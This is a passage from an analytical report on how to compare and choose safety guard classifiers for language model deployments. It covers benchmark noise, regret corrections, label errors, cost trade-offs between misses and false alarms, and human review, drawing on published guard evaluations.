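Suppose ten classifiers all have a true accuracy of 80%, so the true regret of choosing any of them is zero. If the target benchmark has 200 items, the standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points. Assume for now that the classifiers' errors are independent. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will average about 84.4%, while the chosen classifier will average 80%. The expected measured regret is therefore about 4.4 points.

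More than a third of the regrets measured this way would exceed 5 points. With 2,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, the expected regret falls to 1.4 points, and regrets above 5 points would almost never occur.

The table shows how the expected measured regret changes with the number of classifiers and the correlation between their errors when true regret is zero.

| Equally good classifiers | 200 items, independent errors | 200 items, correlation 0.5 | 2,000 items, independent errors | 2,000 items, correlation 0.5 |
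|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Errors usually correlate because all the classifiers judge the same items, and some items are hard for most of them. If two classifiers are each wrong on 20% of items, a correlation of 0.5 means that both are wrong on 12%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. An unusually hard set of items lowers all the scores together without changing the gaps between them. If every pair of classifiers has correlation ρ, the expected regret is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if errors were independent.

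The correlation between two guards' errors can also be negative. Suppose half the items are harmful, one guard flags 40% of the benign items and misses no harmful ones, and another misses 40% of the harmful items and raises no false alarms. Both are 80% accurate, but they never err on the same item. The correlation is −0.25, so the gap between their scores is noisier than it would be if their errors were independent.

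The bias is largest when the best classifiers have similar true accuracy. If one of the ten had a true accuracy of 95%, it would score highest on almost any set of 200 items, and its score would be too low about as often as too high.

F1 can be noisy even on a large benchmark if few of the items are harmful. The ToxicChat test set that Choi and colleagues used has 2,853 prompts, but at ToxicChat's overall prevalence of 7.1%, only about 200 are harmful. For a guard with a recall of 80% and an F1 of 72, the standard error of F1 is about 2.4 points. Even if seven guards were equally good, with independent errors, the expected regret would be about 3.2 points. WildGuard's regret of 1.8 points on ToxicChat is therefore little evidence that another guard is better there, but Llama Guard 3's 18.8 points is far too large to be sampling noise.

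### Resampling the items

Anyone who has each classifier's label for every item can estimate the noise with a bootstrap. This means drawing items at random from each benchmark, with replacement, and recalculating the scores on the drawn items. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the regret varies.

Each resample has to use the same items for every classifier, because separate draws would destroy the correlation between their errors. The winner also has to be chosen again in each resample. Llama Guard 3 would probably overtake ShieldGemma on OpenAI Moderation in roughly half of the resamples, and in those the 39.1-point regret on HarmBench would almost disappear. Keeping ShieldGemma as the winner throughout would make that regret look much more certain than it is.

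Averaging regret over the resamples increases the upward bias instead of correcting it, because resampling adds new noise to scores that already contain some, which raises the highest score further. With ten equally good classifiers and 200 items, the average would be about 6.2 points, compared with 4.4 originally and a true value of zero.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction for language model leaderboards, where the same bias inflates the winner's score. The method measures how far the winner's score in each resample exceeds that model's score on the full benchmark. The average excess estimates how much of a winning score is luck.

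Ordinary resamples can underestimate the winner's luck when the leading models are nearly tied, because accidental gaps in the original scores carry over into the resamples as if they were real. Xu and colleagues therefore draw fewer items, 268 from a benchmark of 500, so that the new noise is larger relative to those gaps. Smaller samples exaggerate the winner's luck, so the researchers then multiply the average excess by √(m/N), where m is the number of items drawn and N is the number in the benchmark.

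The method's estimates of inflation across 14 benchmarks ranged from 0.09 points, on a benchmark with 988 tasks, to 3.86 points, on one with 50. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two systems tied for first place with 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The expected inflation falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

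Xu and colleagues checked the correction by choosing the top model on half the tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The average difference between the two scores was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. The correction can still leave some bias or remove too much, especially when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise.

The same method can correct the top score on a target benchmark. The corrected score minus the chosen classifier's score then estimates how much the deployer would gain by switching to the top-scoring classifier. This gain can be slightly less than the true regret, because the top-scoring classifier may not be the best one.

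The method also assumes that the items are independent. A safety benchmark may contain many jailbreaks written from one template, and a guard that fails on one will often fail on the others. Drawing whole groups of related items would account for this dependence better. When Xu and colleagues drew groups of tasks from the same software project, the correction for SWE-bench Verified hardly changed, but prompts from a single template could be much more alike than those tasks.

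### Comparing two halves of one benchmark

Resampling shows how uncertain a regret is, but it doesn't separate sampling noise from real differences between benchmarks. Randomly splitting the target benchmark into two halves helps separate the two. The classifier that scores highest on the first half will often have some regret on the second. Both halves use the same definition of harm and contain the same kinds of items, so this regret comes from the limited number of items.

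The next step is to choose a classifier on a random sample of the original selection benchmark, the same size as the first half, and measure its regret on the same second half. Both regrets should be averaged over many random splits. If the average regret is 3 points when the classifier is chosen on the first half and 12 points when it is chosen on the selection benchmark, about 9 of the 12 points are due to differences between the benchmarks.

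This subtraction removes the upward bias. Both regrets use the same highest score on the second half, so that score cancels out, leaving the difference between two classifiers' scores on items that nobody used to choose either of them. With ten equally good classifiers and halves of 100 items, both regrets would average about 6.2 points, and the difference would average zero.

The samples have to be the same size because small samples give noisier choices. *STRABLE* (2026) applies this principle to methods that predict one column of a data table from the others. It ranks the methods on 108 tables from eight fields, then compares each field's ranking with the overall one. To see how much disagreement chance alone would produce, it repeats the comparison with random groups of tables that match each field in size. The ranking on the six food tables had a Kendall correlation of only 0.27 with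 the overall ranking, clearly lower than for random groups of six. Education was borderline, and the other six fields were no more unusual than random groups.

*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "low convergent validity" for tests of the same capability that rank models differently. In one of its examples, the leading models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism came almost last on text-completion items about the same subject. If the regret between two safety benchmarks is clearly larger than the regret between halves of one benchmark, that is evidence of the same problem.

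This check requires each guard's label for every item, which the score tables from Choi and colleagues and from Manohararajah and Thangarasa don't include. For those results, only a rough calculation like the one for ToxicChat is possible.

### How many benchmarks are enough to find the best classifier?

A deployer who tests on several benchmarks and averages the scores needs only the classifier in first place, which can take far fewer benchmarks than settling the full order. *STRABLE* derives a limit on how often two independent collections of datasets will disagree about the winner:

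probability of disagreement ≤ 2(k − 1) × Φ(−ρ₁√N)

Here k is the number of candidates, N is the number of datasets in each collection, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For each rival, we divide the best candidate's average lead by the standard deviation of that lead across datasets, and ρ₁ is the smallest of these ratios. With seven candidates, the limit falls below 5% once each collection has 7 datasets if ρ₁ is 1, or 28 datasets if ρ₁ is 0.5.

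A rival that is far behind on average can still be hard to rule out if its results vary a lot. Among the newer guards in Manohararajah and Thangarasa's comparison, the larger Qwen3Guard leads Llama Guard 4 by an average of 14.1 points across seven prompt benchmarks, but leads the smaller Qwen3Guard by only 1.8. The ratios are much closer, at 1.2 and 0.96, because the lead over Llama Guard 4 ranges from 1 to 32 points.

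Putting 0.96 into the formula gives a limit of about 3% for four guards and seven benchmarks. This is probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes the benchmarks are independent draws from one population, and two of the seven are versions of Aegis. The comparison favoured Qwen3Guard in other ways too.

The number of datasets needed to rank all the candidates depends on the smallest ratio between any two of them, which *STRABLE* calls ρ_min. Finding only the best candidate takes a fraction (ρ_min/ρ₁)² of that number, which is one sixteenth if ρ₁ is four times ρ_min. The reduction is smaller for the four newer guards. Their closest pair is the smaller Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, with a ratio of 0.61, so finding the best guard takes about 40% as many benchmarks as ranking all four. There is no reduction if the closest pair includes the best candidate.

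These results concern the number of benchmarks, and adding more prompts to one benchmark is no substitute.

### Errors from the test setup

Adding items also can't remove differences that come from how someone runs the test. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) measured how much these differences can change a ranking. It tested three open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks, including XSTest and TruthfulQA. It kept the items fixed and varied the prompt wording, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method. One scoring method reads the model's written answer, and the other compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. All three models ran in the same 48 configurations on four of the benchmarks and in 12 on the fifth.

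On every benchmark, at least one pair of models changed order between configurations. For one pair on TruthfulQA, 47.9% of configurations gave the less common order. On XSTest, all six possible orders of the three models occurred. When Li and colleagues left out the less standard prompts and settings, five of the six orders still occurred on XSTest, but the reversals on CrowS-Pairs disappeared.

Mixing the two scoring methods explains part of the result on TruthfulQA. The highest share of configurations that reversed a pair was 36.1% with written answers alone, and no pair reversed with probabilities alone.

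The choice of items mattered less in a smaller check. Li and colleagues drew three random samples, each with 80% of the TruthfulQA items, and compared the model rankings under four standard configurations. Apart from one tie, the rankings stayed the same across samples. But samples this large share most of their items, so the check probably understates the noise from choosing items.

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether six models' answers to the 400 HarmBench behaviours were harmful. Claude judged the answers with 12 prompts that all used the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt.

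The rankings changed much less than the rates, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.89 between prompts. Most reversals were among models in the middle of the ranking. When Zhang resampled the behaviours, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed order between at least two prompts in 83.6% of the resamples. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every prompt.

MiniMax M2 was the safest model under 11 of the 12 prompts and tied with GPT-4.1 under the other. Someone who chose the safest model under one prompt would therefore have had no regret under any other, unless they used the prompt with the tie and picked GPT-4.1. In that case, their regret would have been at most 5 points in the harmful-answer rate. MiniMax M2's first place is less certain than these results suggest, because it and GPT-4.1 changed order between prompts in about half of the resamples.

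Both studies rank chat models, so their reversal rates and correlations can't be applied directly to guards. Many guards come with a fixed prompt and run without random sampling, which removes some of the choices that Li and colleagues had. A guard that accepts a written policy leaves more choices to the tester, including the policy's wording. Testing a guard may also require setting a threshold or deciding how to count a "controversial" label.

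Zhang's judge does the same job as an output guard, though, and its results, like Fomin's, show how far a prompt can move a classifier's operating point. Anyone calculating regret for guards that take written instructions should repeat the calculation with each reasonable setup. If the winner changes, part of the regret may come from the setup rather than a difference between the benchmarks.

Sometimes a language model also supplies the correct answers for a guard benchmark. *PolyGuard* (2025), which presents a multilingual guard and is separate from the similarly named *Poly-Guard*, used GPT-4o to label two sets of prompts. Because the instructions affect the labels, the team labelled each prompt twice, once with Llama Guard 3's instructions and once with those of the first Aegis guard. A guard trained on either policy could have an advantage on the labels that follow that policy.

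### Wrong labels

Human labels contain mistakes too. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a classifier with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of:

a × (1 − 2e) + e

If 5% of labels are wrong at random, classifiers with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 86% and 77%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9, but the order stays the same. Random mistakes therefore make close classifiers harder to separate without favouring any of them. Systematic mistakes are worse because they can favour some classifiers over others. If annotators wrongly mark a whole type of harmless prompt as harmful, classifiers that make the same mistake gain points, and adding more items with the same fault won't remove this bias.

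Guard developers report that many of their models' apparent errors come from wrong or ambiguous benchmark labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces two input guards, reviews their remaining failures and concludes that most of the apparent misses are benchmark mislabels. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports a manual check of some errors on five benchmarks and attributes a substantial share to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. Some items are fragments such as "Like a gun?", which are hard to judge without the rest of the conversation. The check also found real mistakes, where the guard reacted to alarming words and ignored the context.

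These reviews can't show how many labels are wrong overall. The developers were judging their own guards' failures and had a reason to blame the benchmark. Reviewing only failures also misses items where the guard's output matches a wrong label, so the corrections can only raise that guard's score.

When two candidates score closely, a fairer check is to relabel every item on which they disagree, without showing the reviewers which guard gave which answer. Items on which both guards give the same answer can't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose two guards disagree on 100 of 2,000 items, and the first matches the benchmark's label on 55 of them and the second on the other 45. The first guard leads by half a percentage point. If six of those 55 labels are wrong and the other 94 are right, the second guard is ahead, 51 to 49.

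*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines 32,460 items from nine datasets, including Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat, BeaverTails and OpenAI Moderation, under one list of 15 harm categories. Several language models check the labels, and people settle the disputed cases. Because this puts all the items under a single policy, a changed label doesn't necessarily mean that the original was wrong under its own policy.

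*CourtGuard* (2026) audited WildGuard's labels using a single verdict of safe or unsafe. WildGuard has separate labels for whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the model refused. The audit found that many labels changed because one verdict can't represent all three. For example, a model may say it refuses and then give harmful help anyway. Other changes came from borderline cases where the audit's safety policy set a different limit from WildGuard's.

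## When is the loss large enough to change a deployment decision?

A deployer who finds a regret of 5 F1 points, and has good reason to think it isn't noise, still can't tell from that number alone whether switching guards is worthwhile. F1 combines misses and false alarms, which harm the deployer to different degrees. The deployer first has to work out how much of the regret comes from each kind of error, then estimate how many of each will occur in live traffic.

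### From F1 points to messages

A guard that misses 10% of harmful items and flags 10% of benign ones has an F1 of 90 on a benchmark where half the items are harmful. Another guard could score 85 by missing 18.7% of harmful items while still flagging 10% of benign ones, or by flagging 21.8% of benign items while still missing 10% of harmful ones.

Suppose these error rates hold on 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 10,000 (1%) are harmful and 990,000 are benign. Raising the miss rate by five percentage points would add 500 missed harmful messages a day, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point would add 9,900 false alarms.

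| Guard | F1 on the benchmark | Harmful messages missed per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guard | 90 | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Guard with more misses | 85 | 1,870 | 99,000 |
| Guard with more false alarms | 85 | 1,000 | 215,000 |

Choosing either of the lower two guards gives a regret of 5 points. One lets through 870 more harmful messages a day, and the other wrongly flags about 116,000 more benign ones.

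### The cost of each error

To compare guards that make different errors, a deployer can calculate the expected cost per item:

expected cost = prevalence × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

If one guard misses less but raises more false alarms, it is the cheaper of the two only when a miss costs enough. The break-even point, measured in false alarms per miss, is:

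break-even = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence × increase in false-alarm rate / reduction in miss rate

At 1% prevalence, a guard that lowers the miss rate by 5 points and raises the false-alarm rate by 1 point breaks even when a miss costs 19.8 times as much as a false alarm (99 × 1/5). Per million inputs, this is 9,900 extra false alarms divided by 500 extra catches. A deployer needs only the ratio of the two costs, which may be easier to estimate than either cost in dollars.

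Treating every miss as equally harmful is a simplification. On a social platform, a harmful post that nobody sees does little damage. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) therefore weights each post awaiting review by its expected number of policy-violating views, and notes that Meta, YouTube and Snapchat track similar measures. A deployer can also weight misses by type of harm, if it knows the guard's miss rate for each type.

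### Error rates on identical items

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports both error rates for general language models and dedicated guards tested on the same items. It combines seven existing benchmarks into one task, in which a model either flags an item or doesn't. Four are BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard and the first Aegis. The others are Ethics, which describes moral and immoral actions; ToxiGen, which contains statements about social groups; and ToxiChat, which contains conversations derived from Reddit and is separate from ToxicChat. Each benchmark supplies 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful, and keeps its own definition of harm.

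The table shows average error rates. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful items and the F1 for benign items. The guards' averages leave out Ethics because their developers didn't train them to judge everyday morality.

| Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.7% | 18.6% | 86.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.5% | 27.2% | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 15.1% | 79.3 |
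| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 40.3% | 73.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.1% | 9.8% | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 84.8% | 44.3 |
| WildGuard (guard) | 10.9% | 13.1% | – |
| Aegis 7B (guard) | 16.7% | 18.7% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (guard) | 34.5% | 4.8% | – |
| ShieldGemma 9B (guard) | 50.2% | 3.8% | – |

Llama-3.1-8B flags most of the benign items, while OLMo-2-7B misses more than half of the harmful ones. All four guards raise fewer false alarms than the average general model, but two of them miss a third or more of the harmful items. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which helps explain its high miss rate. The WildGuard and Aegis guards have an advantage here because their training data overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names.

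Hu also recalculated the macro-F1 ranking with each benchmark left out in turn. The order of the five smaller general models never changed, and it also stayed the same in 200 random draws of 100 items per benchmark. Anyone choosing among these models by average score would therefore have picked Gemma whichever benchmark was left out, which is evidence against large regret when choosing by average score.

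The evidence is limited because neighbouring models in this ranking are 3 to 20 points apart and each recalculated average still shares six benchmarks with the original. The test also didn't rank the guards or Qwen2.5-32B, which ran at mixed numerical precision.

Choosing by one benchmark is less safe even in this pool. Gemma's balanced accuracy, calculated from the per-benchmark error rates, is the highest of the five models on five benchmarks and ties with OLMo's on WildGuard. But Qwen2.5-7B leads on XSTest, and choosing it on that basis would lose 14.0 points on Ethics and 6.5 on BeaverTails. Choosing OLMo on the basis of its tied WildGuard score would lose 26 points on BeaverTails.

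### When the higher-scoring model costs more

Choosing Qwen2.5-7B over Gemma-2-9B loses 3.1 points of macro-F1. Gemma's miss rate is 18.6 points lower, but its false-alarm rate is 12.1 points higher. On data that is half harmful, Gemma is the better choice if the deployer considers a miss more than 0.65 times as bad as a false alarm, as most probably would.

Live traffic usually contains far less harm. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) presents ModerationBench, which includes 1,000 posts drawn at random from the social network Bluesky. Two members of the research team labelled each post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe.

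*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports an even lower figure. It estimates that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, based on 540,000 labelled tweets posted on one day in September 2022.

The next table applies the two models' average error rates to a million items at different prevalences.

| Share of items that are harmful | Extra harmful items Gemma catches | Extra false alarms Gemma raises | Break-even, in false alarms per miss |
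|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (about the level in Safety-Flag) | 93,000 | 60,500 | 0.65 |
| 7.1% (ToxicChat) | 13,200 | 112,400 | 8.5 |
| 2.7% (random Bluesky posts) | 5,000 | 117,700 | 23 |
| 1% | 1,900 | 119,800 | 64 |
| 0.29% (hateful tweets) | 540 | 120,600 | 224 |

At the Bluesky prevalence, Gemma is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm. A deployer who considers a miss 10 times as bad should prefer Qwen, even though Gemma has the higher F1 on the balanced benchmarks.

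The break-even of 23 is only a rough guide. The 2.7% comes from about 27 unsafe posts, and across its 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.9% to 3.9%, the break-even falls from 34 to 16. It also varies by benchmark, from 11 with the error rates on BeaverTails to 31 with those on WildGuard. On XSTest neither model misses anything, so Gemma's extra false alarms bring no benefit.

Even the order of the answer options matters. In the main tests, option A meant "flag". When Hu swapped the letters, Gemma's false-alarm rate on WildGuard fell from 25% to 6% and its miss rate rose from 12% to 30%. Qwen's rates with the same swap were 6% and 33%. Gemma then did at least as well as Qwen on both measures, so choosing between them no longer involved a trade-off.

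Error rates from benchmarks may not carry over to posts on Bluesky. In the study by Majumdar and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 flagged 11.5% of random posts when using its own safety policy. Only 9% of its flags were correct, and it caught 42% of the unsafe posts. Llama 4 Scout, the general model from which Meta developed Llama Guard 4, was given Bluesky's policy in its prompt. It caught 83% of the unsafe posts, and 30% of its flags were correct.

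#### Comparing a guard with no guard

Hu applied the same cost formula to the general models over a range of prevalences and cost ratios. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest cost in most cases. OLMo had the lowest when at most 5% of the content was harmful, unless misses were heavily penalized, and Gemma only when harmful content was common and misses were heavily penalized.

This analysis compares models only with each other, not with the option of flagging nothing. At 5% prevalence, OLMo makes about 12 errors per 100 items, while a system that flags nothing makes 5. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the deployer would do better without OLMo. At its average error rates, OLMo is never the best option, because wherever it does less harm than Qwen2.5-32B, flagging nothing does less harm than OLMo.

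Automatic blocking is worthwhile only if missing one harmful item does more harm than the false alarms the guard raises for each one it catches. Llama Guard 4 had a precision of 9% on the Bluesky posts, or about ten false alarms per catch. Unless a guard is very precise, using it to block mostly harmless traffic therefore makes sense only if a miss is considerably worse than a false alarm.

### Comparing guards at a fixed false-alarm budget

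Some deployers can't quantify the harm of a miss but know what share of benign messages they can tolerate flagging, such as 1%. They can adjust each guard's threshold until it flags that share, so that the guards differ only in misses. With a million messages a day, 1% of them harmful, each percentage point of regret in the miss rate means 100 more missed messages a day.

Two classifiers with similar F1 scores can catch very different shares of harmful items under the same limit on false alarms. Na compared LeanGuard, a small guard that gives its verdict directly, with GuardReasoner-1B, which writes out its reasoning first. LeanGuard's average F1 score was 82.9 and GuardReasoner's was 82.05. With false alarms limited to 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%. At the traffic level above, LeanGuard would catch 3,470 more harmful items a day with the same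 number of false alarms.

Na developed LeanGuard, so an independent test would be useful. The proposed explanation is that the reasoning guard scores almost every item near 0 or 1, which leaves few intermediate scores for a threshold to separate. A strict limit on false flags would then remove most of the correct flags too.

The size of the budget also matters. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets a guard's threshold on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, then measures how many of 105 test requests the guard catches. The next table applies those results to a million messages at 1% prevalence.

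| False-alarm budget | Share caught | Harmful messages caught per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 2,400 | 9,900 |
| 5% | 62% | 6,200 | 49,500 |
| 10% | 68% | 6,800 | 99,000 |

Raising the budget from 1% to 5% adds about 10 false alarms for each extra catch, and raising it from 5% to 10% adds more than 80 for each.

A false-alarm budget holds only for the kind of benign messages used to set it. In the same study, a fine-tuned version of the guard caught 89% of the test requests at the 1% setting, but that threshold flagged 9.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Llama Guard 3 8B shows an even larger relative difference at its default setting. It flagged 4.8% of the benign items in Safety-Flag, but an average of 0.06% of the queries in five ordinary datasets used by the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026). On 990,000 benign messages, those rates would produce about 47,500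 and 600 false alarms, respectively.

Many published results don't allow this comparison. *Poly-Guard* uses only the guards' final labels, so readers can't adjust the thresholds. Safety-Flag provides scores, but each benchmark has only about 100 benign items, so a 1% false-positive limit would depend on a single item.

If a guard's scores are reliable probabilities, a deployer who knows the cost ratio (how many false alarms are as bad as one miss) can set the threshold directly. Flagging an item reduces expected cost when its probability of being harmful is above 1 / (1 + cost ratio). If a miss is as bad as 23 false alarms, the threshold is about 4%.

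Raw scores are often too confident to guide this decision. The general models Hu tested had an average confidence of 94% but were right 74% of the time. Temperature scaling, which divides each model's log-odds by one fitted number, reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fit used balanced data, so a deployer would have to adjust it for the share of unsafe content in live traffic.

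### Price, speed and human review

A guard with a small regret may still be the better choice if it costs less to run. On the random Bluesky posts, Google's commercial Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 60 and its open model Gemma 4 had 52. Both caught 67% of the unsafe posts, so the 8-point regret from choosing Gemma comes entirely from its extra false alarms, about 10,000 per million posts.

Majumdar and colleagues paid between $26 and $49 to run Gemini on all 4,000 posts in ModerationBench, depending on how much of Bluesky's policy they included. A million posts would cost about $12,000 at the upper price, so Gemini is worth buying only if avoiding a false alarm is worth more than about $1.20, before subtracting the cost of running Gemma. The team measured Gemma's speed at 49 posts a minute, so handling a million posts a day would take about 14 copies. These estimates are all rough because they depend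 on so few unsafe posts.

The cost of a false alarm depends on what happens after the flag. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds checking each flagged post and earns $20 an hour, the wage Tonneau and colleagues assume, a false alarm costs 17 cents and Gemma is probably the better choice. If the system blocks a paying customer's message without review, the cost could easily exceed $1.20.

Speed can also outweigh a small regret. Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less computation than the reasoning guard. *GMP* (2026), a content-moderation benchmark, similarly finds that mid-sized general models can handle most routine moderation, while the largest may be too slow and expensive for real-time use. A deployer can also combine guards. *SafeRoute* (2025) trains a small classifier to identify which items need a larger guard, although it may do this poorly if the training data doesn't represent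 the hard cases.

Human review can eliminate a regret. Hu ranked each model's decisions by confidence and measured the errors that would remain if people reviewed the least confident ones.

| Model | Error rate with no review | After reviewing 20% of items | After reviewing 50% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |

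Without human review, Gemma's error rate is 3.2 points lower than Qwen's. Among the items still handled automatically, that gap shrinks to 1.1 points when people review a fifth of the items and disappears when they review half. Review helps OLMo much less, because its confidence poorly predicts which of its answers are wrong.

Reviewing half of a million daily messages at 30 seconds each would take more than 4,000 hours a day, so most large services could review only a small share. Review also has to cost less than the errors it prevents. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) tests its method for deciding when to ask a person by setting the cost of a review at 40% to 90% of the cost of a mistake. At 40%, reviewing an item lowers the expected cost only if the automatic label has more than a 40% chance of being wrong, assuming the reviewer is always right.

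When reviewers make the final decision, how well the classifier ranks items matters more than its F1. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which any classifier had both high precision and high recall on ordinary tweets. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so reviewers could find many of them by checking the highest-scoring tweets first.

The number of reviewers then limits the benefit. In the study's simulation, Twitter's reported staffing levels prevented only 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% of that engagement for English would have cost an estimated 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. A platform in this position may gain more from hiring reviewers than from replacing a classifier that trails the best by a few F1 points.

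### Failures that most moderation systems miss

All of these comparisons assume that the benchmarks contain the failures a deployer cares about. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on real incidents. They reviewed more than 700 reports and collected 68 documented conversations in which a chatbot had misbehaved. They also wrote a corrected version of each to test for false alarms.

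The table shows how many conversations each system flagged. It gives counts because the published false-positive rates use the number of flags as the denominator instead of the number of safe conversations.

| System | Documented failures flagged, out of 68 | Corrected conversations flagged, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 52 | 35 |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 8 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
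| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 |
| OpenAI moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| *General models used as judges* | | |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 |

Granite Guardian caught five more failures than Llama Guard but still missed half of all the failures. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which these systems can't detect reliably without a source of facts to check against. Others involved unauthorised promises to customers or remarks that embarrassed the company. For a deployer worried about such failures, finding a system that covers them could matter far more than avoiding a few points of regret when choosing between two guards that don't.

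The general models did much better, partly because their prompt listed the hazard categories that Le Jeune and colleagues had derived from these same incidents. GPT-4o also drafted the corrected conversations, which may have made it easier for GPT-4o to recognise them as safe. The team warns against treating such a small set as a quantitative benchmark. The set also draws on public reports, so it omits failures that companies kept private.

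The incidents also show that the severity of a miss can vary widely. The deployer made no operational change in 69% of them, made a fix in 19%, and shut the system down in 12%. The average severity of a miss may therefore depend heavily on a few serious cases, which are hard to predict from a benchmark.

### Deciding whether a loss is material

Research on guards doesn't appear to have an accepted threshold for when a loss in performance is material, and Hu doesn't propose one. A contract or regulation may impose a limit on a particular product. Otherwise, deployers have to work out the consequences of a loss themselves.

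A deployer can calculate the daily cost of each guard, including computing and review, and check whether switching would save more than the switch itself costs. The deployer should repeat the calculation with low and high estimates of prevalence, the error rates and the cost ratio. If the saving exceeds the cost of switching under all of these estimates, the loss is large enough to justify the switch. If the better choice depends on which plausible estimates are used, the deployer needs more information before switching.

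For example, the average error rates of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard in Safety-Flag imply F1 scores of about 77 and 88 on balanced data, so choosing Llama Guard 3 gives a regret of 11 points. We assume that both cost the same to run and that the deployer believes a miss is 5 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

| | 1% of messages harmful | 7.1% of messages harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Extra harmful messages WildGuard catches, per million | 2,360 | 16,800 |
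| Extra false alarms WildGuard raises, per million | 82,200 | 77,100 |
| Break-even, in false alarms per miss | 35 | 4.6 |
| Cheaper guard if a miss costs 5 to 20 false alarms | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |

Over the whole range of miss weights, Llama Guard 3 has the lower weighted error at 1% prevalence, despite the 11-point regret, and WildGuard has the lower weighted error at 7.1%. WildGuard's advantage at 7.1% is equivalent to about 6,700 false alarms per million messages if a miss counts as 5 false alarms, and 258,000 if it counts as 20. The smaller advantage might not justify the work of switching.

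The error rates are the least reliable inputs to this calculation. Llama Guard 3's false-alarm rate, for example, varies widely across benign datasets. A deployer with mostly harmless traffic can estimate a guard's false-alarm rate without labelling anything, because the share of all messages that the guard flags differs from that rate by no more than the prevalence of harmful messages. If 1% of messages are harmful and a guard flags 6% of the traffic, its false-alarm rate must be between 5% and 7%. The miss rate is harder to estimate because the deployer has to find enough harmful messages, including ones that the guard didn't flag.

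## Which ways of choosing reduce the regret?

A deployer with scores from several benchmarks can choose the guard with the highest average. This works well if live traffic resembles the whole mixture of benchmarks and a point on one benchmark matters as much as a point on another. A more cautious deployer can choose the guard with the lowest worst-case regret, in case traffic resembles the benchmark where that guard falls furthest behind the best one, though a single unusual benchmark can then decide the choice. In the invented example of P, Q and R, both rules pick Q.

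These two rules need only published scores. Of the others, a shortlist needs a second round of testing, weighting needs a measure of how closely each benchmark resembles the deployment, and a local test needs labelled messages from the deployer's own users.

### Testing a rule on a held-out benchmark

A rule can be tested by choosing a guard using all the benchmarks but one, then measuring that guard's regret on the one left out. This is repeated for every benchmark, and the regrets are averaged. The left-out benchmark stands in for traffic that the deployer hasn't seen.

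Scores on the target benchmark must play no part in the choice. Kwon and colleagues found that earlier tests of selection methods for vision-language models had leaked information about the target in two ways. The methods' developers had used the target task to decide which inputs their methods should use. They had also given the methods each model's ImageNet accuracy while counting ImageNet as one of the targets. Fixing both problems lowered the methods' ranking scores by an average of 14%.

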